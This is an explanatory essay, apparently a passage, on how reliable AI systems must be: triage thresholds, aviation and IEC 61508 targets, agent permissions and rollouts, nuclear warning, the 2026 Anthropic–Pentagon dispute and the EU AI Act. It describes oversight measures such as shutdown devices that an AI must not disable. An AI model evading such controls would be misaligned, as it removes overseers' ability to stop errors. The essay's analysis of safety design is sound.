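If a person is right 95% of the time and asking them costs $50, the threshold for relying on the AI instead is 90% when an error costs $1,000 and 94.995% when it costs $1,000,000. As errors become more expensive, the threshold rises towards the person's accuracy, not 100%.

The value of h has to apply to the kind of case in question. Doctors who are right 95% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time on the unusual cases that also make the model unsure. If the model is 85% sure of its answer in one of those cases, deferring to a doctor would make an error more likely.

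Medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency, needs two thresholds because its two kinds of error have very different costs. In this invented example, telling a patient with an emergency to wait costs $1,000,000 on average, and sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily costs $1,000. A nurse's assessment costs $50. The nurse misses 5% of emergencies and sends 20% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. If r is the probability that the patient has an emergency, the expected losses are as follows.

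| Decision | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|
| Tell the patient to wait | 1,000,000r |
| Send the patient to the emergency department | 1,000(1 − r) |
| Ask the nurse | 50 + 50,000r + 200(1 − r) |

Comparing the three gives the range of risk in which asking the nurse is best. The range depends on how good the nurse is.

| Who is available | Software tells the patient to wait | Software sends the patient to the emergency department |
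|---|---|---|
| Nurse who misses 5% of emergencies | Risk below 0.026% | Risk above 1.5% |
| Nurse who misses 20% of emergencies | Risk below 0.031% | Risk above 0.37% |
| Nobody | Risk below 0.1% | Risk above 0.1% |

With the better nurse, the software should reassure a patient by itself only if its confidence exceeds 99.97%, but it can raise an alarm once the risk reaches 1.5%. If no nurse is available, it should reassure some patients it would otherwise have referred.

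These thresholds work only if the software's probabilities are accurate, and low probabilities are hard to check. By the rule of three, showing that the patients the software reassures have an average risk below 0.026% requires about 11,400 such patients with no emergencies among them.

### Where the calculation breaks down

For rarer disasters, any estimate of the probability may be little more than a guess. Suppose an AI agent saves $50 per use but could cause a loss of $100 million. The agent breaks even at one disaster per 2 million uses, and confirming that the rate is that low would take about 6 million uses without a disaster. Engineers might think there is a 90% chance that the true rate is one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The expected loss is then $109 per use, of which $100 comes from the less likely rate, so the decision depends almost entirely on how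 much probability they assign to that rate.

Some errors also cause irreversible harm, such as a patient's death, which a company can't put right with a refund. Even small risks of such a loss add up when taken repeatedly. A company that accepts a 1% chance of ruin each year has about an 18% chance of being ruined within 20 years, even if the risk looked worthwhile every time.

The calculation also leaves out whether errors happen together. Suppose 10,000 patients a year take a dangerous combination of drugs, and doctors independently miss it 5% of the time. The expected number of patients who go unwarned is 500, and the actual number will almost always be between 430 and 570. If every clinic instead uses the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model misses the combination every time, the expected number is still 500. But the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, and hospitals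 prepared for 500 poisonings may be unable to treat 10,000. However, once someone notices the shared model's mistake, a single update can correct it in every clinic.

### What safety engineering requires

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is much stricter than the accident rate it came from. Regulators began with a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

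1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. For large passenger aircraft, regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

Because it would be infeasible to prove by testing that software meets the number, they instead require developers to follow stricter procedures as the possible harm increases. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code back to written requirements. Rabanser and colleagues add that US regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. A large language model fits these rules badly, because its individual parameters don't correspond to written requirements.

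IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one scale for functions that operate no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that operate more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
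|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

A rarely used function meets the SIL 4 requirement if its failure probability is below 10^−4. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement as below 10^−5, which is the strict end of the SIL 4 band.

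A SIL applies to a particular safety function, so engineers can still use unreliable components elsewhere in a system. An AI system that adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor may make frequent mistakes without causing an explosion if a separate shutdown device meets the required level. The device can be simple enough to analyse completely, but the AI must not be able to disable it. Meeting the numerical target is not sufficient, because the standard also covers how developers design and check a system. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

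Pan and colleagues argue that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, evidence, and an operational envelope, the stated conditions under which the claim is meant to hold. For AI, the envelope includes the intended users, kinds of input, connected tools and any expected attacks. A triage tool's envelope might cover adults with available medical records who describe chest pain in English. Simple rules can send children and patients without records straight to a nurse. Unusual combinations of symptoms are harder to screen out because the model will answer even if its training covered nothing similar.

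Engineers combine all this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar case for reliability, which would list the changes that require new evidence, such as a new model or a different collection of documents. If a system changes itself as it learns, they want developers to treat every lasting change as a new version, retest the system, and have a person confirm the consequential changes.

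Collecting this many cases is difficult when AI models change so quickly. If the triage software reassures 100 patients a day, collecting 11,400 clean cases takes 114 days, which is too long if the vendor replaces the model every three months. The hospital can insist on keeping one version for longer, or replay recorded cases with known outcomes through each new model. Replaying is much faster, but the results are less convincing if developers have used the same cases to improve the model.

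### Making errors less severe

Changes to the surrounding system can reduce the harm from errors the model still makes. The triage software could be allowed to move patients up the queue but not down. It then couldn't delay a patient directly, although too many false alarms would make everyone else wait longer.

Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent written operating procedures that list the tools it may use, the actions it must not take, when it should stop or ask for help, and which actions a person must confirm. Training a model to follow these rules is useful, but Pan and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

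Delaying an action's effects can make it reversible. A bank that holds large payments for 24 hours gives customers time to report a mistake, but this annoys those who need the money immediately. In medicine, ordering another blood test is usually easier to reverse than giving a drug, so a hospital might let software do only the first without approval.

A staged rollout limits how many people a new fault can affect. Suppose a fault occurs in one use in 10,000, the system has a million uses a day, and staff need three days to notice the problem. A full launch would cause about 300 failures in that time, while a launch to 1% of users would cause about three. But staff might take longer to notice a fault that appears only once a day, and a rollout lasting a few weeks would not reveal that software had missed slow-growing cancers.

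Checks and rollouts also depend on people reporting problems to someone who can act. Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her theory, as Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technology. Each level needs feedback from the one below, and accidents happen when constraints are missing or feedback is late or wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues add that a company that denies a failure delays this feedback and can prolong the harm.

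Rabanser and colleagues observe that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes their failures more damaging. More autonomy leaves fewer chances to stop an error. If a wrong payment costs $10,000 and the agent's owner accepts an expected loss of $1 per use, at most one use in 10,000 can result in a wrong payment.

| What the agent may do | Average loss per error | Highest acceptable error rate |
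|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment for a person who catches 90% of errors | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pay after a delay in which people catch half of the errors | $5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Pay immediately | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pay immediately, repeating any error across 100 accounts | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An agent with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would be acceptable in the first role and unacceptable in the others.

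A single safety score can hide differences in the frequency and severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

### Nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement mentions only the decision, whereas the American commitment also covers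 the information that reaches a president. All of these are political statements with no means of verification.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose a system detects every attack, and on any given day the chance of a false alarm is one in a million and the chance of a real attack is one in 10 million. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

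In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The incident is only weak evidence for human control, because another officer might have trusted the system.

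The threshold formula doesn't help here, because nobody can measure how accurately people or machines recognise a nuclear attack. There has never been a large missile attack to test them on. The main argument for automation is that missiles can arrive within minutes, leaving people almost no time to think. Submarines that can survive a first strike reduce this pressure, because a government that can still retaliate later doesn't have to act on an uncertain warning.

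### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Decisions about conventional weapons are more varied, and some defensive systems already fire with little human involvement. In 2026 a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether current AI is reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

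Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research on reliability. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei also cited the "basic unpredictability" of today's models and argued that Congress should ultimately set the limits. The objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on civil liberties, so better reliability would not remove it.

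Anthropic's reliability argument is plausible given how inconsistent models can be, but the statement gives no error rate and no target at which autonomous weapons would become acceptable. It also doesn't compare Claude with soldiers in the same situation, who make mistakes under fire.

The government held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It was also concerned about dependability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation, and said it had expected officials to call in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This is a serious objection, because software that blocks an order while a missile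 is approaching can also lead to deaths. The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

After Anthropic refused, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products and designated it a supply-chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, denied the company due process, and violated the supply-chain law the Pentagon had invoked. It found that Anthropic could not view, change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, and that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. The court also recognised that the Pentagon was free to choose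 another supplier.

The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that enforcing restrictions honestly and openly was not the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit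 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

Anthropic and the government both used the unpredictability of AI to support their case. Anthropic worried that an autonomous weapon would attack the wrong target, while the government worried that Anthropic's software would fail to act when ordered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas described the model as "still unpredictable" at the appeal hearing. Neither ruling decided how reliable an AI system must be before it can control a weapon.

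### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on accuracy and human oversight, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, such as those that triage emergency patients.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Some high-risk systems identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For some of these, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such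 as policing and border control.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developers measured it. Developers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups. If it continues to learn after release, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence its later behaviour. Under a separate article, a substantially modified system must be assessed again for compliance, much as changing a model invalidates its safety case.

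Neither article sets a numerical limit comparable to a SIL. The Act relies on technical standards for the detail, and a system that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

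Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Articles 14 and 15 therefore do not yet bind developers of triage software, though medical device rules and ordinary liability law may.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and argues that postponing them only bought time. Someone more worried about the risks could object that hospitals will use many such systems before the requirements take effect. Both can reasonably complain that developers still can't tell what level of accuracy will count as appropriate.

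### The cost of caution

Keeping a useful system out of service also leads to deaths, but they are less visible. Investigators can examine the advice if a patient dies after software gives bad advice, but probably nobody will ever know if a patient dies because a nurse missed something the software would have caught.

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that, in most of their scenarios, introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The same reasoning applies to triage. If software would reduce missed emergencies in a region from 200 a year to 150, waiting four years for stronger evidence would mean 200 more missed emergencies.

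This argument assumes that the software is better, which is often what people disagree about. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it would prevent 50 missed emergencies a year and a 40% chance that it would cause 100 more. Using it throughout the region would add an average of ten missed emergencies a year. But the region could instead try it for a year and keep it only if it worked.

| Four-year plan | Expected change in missed emergencies | Extra missed emergencies in the first year if the software is worse |
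|---|---|---|
| Don't use it | 0 | 0 |
| Use it everywhere for all four years | 40 more | 100 |
| Use it everywhere, and withdraw it after a year if it is worse | 80 fewer | 100 |
| Try it in a tenth of the region, then expand or stop | 89 fewer | 10 |

The small trial has the best expected result and does much less damage if the software is bad. A year should usually be long enough to tell the difference, since that tenth of the region would have, on average, about 15 missed emergencies if the software is better and 30 if it is worse. The trial still exposes some patients to a risk for the benefit of others, so the hospitals should tell those patients and watch the results closely enough to stop early if needed.

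The trial also can't rule out a rare fault that would affect thousands of patients at once. If the region expands the software after a good year, it still needs nurses who can take over and a way to switch the software off in every hospital on the same day.
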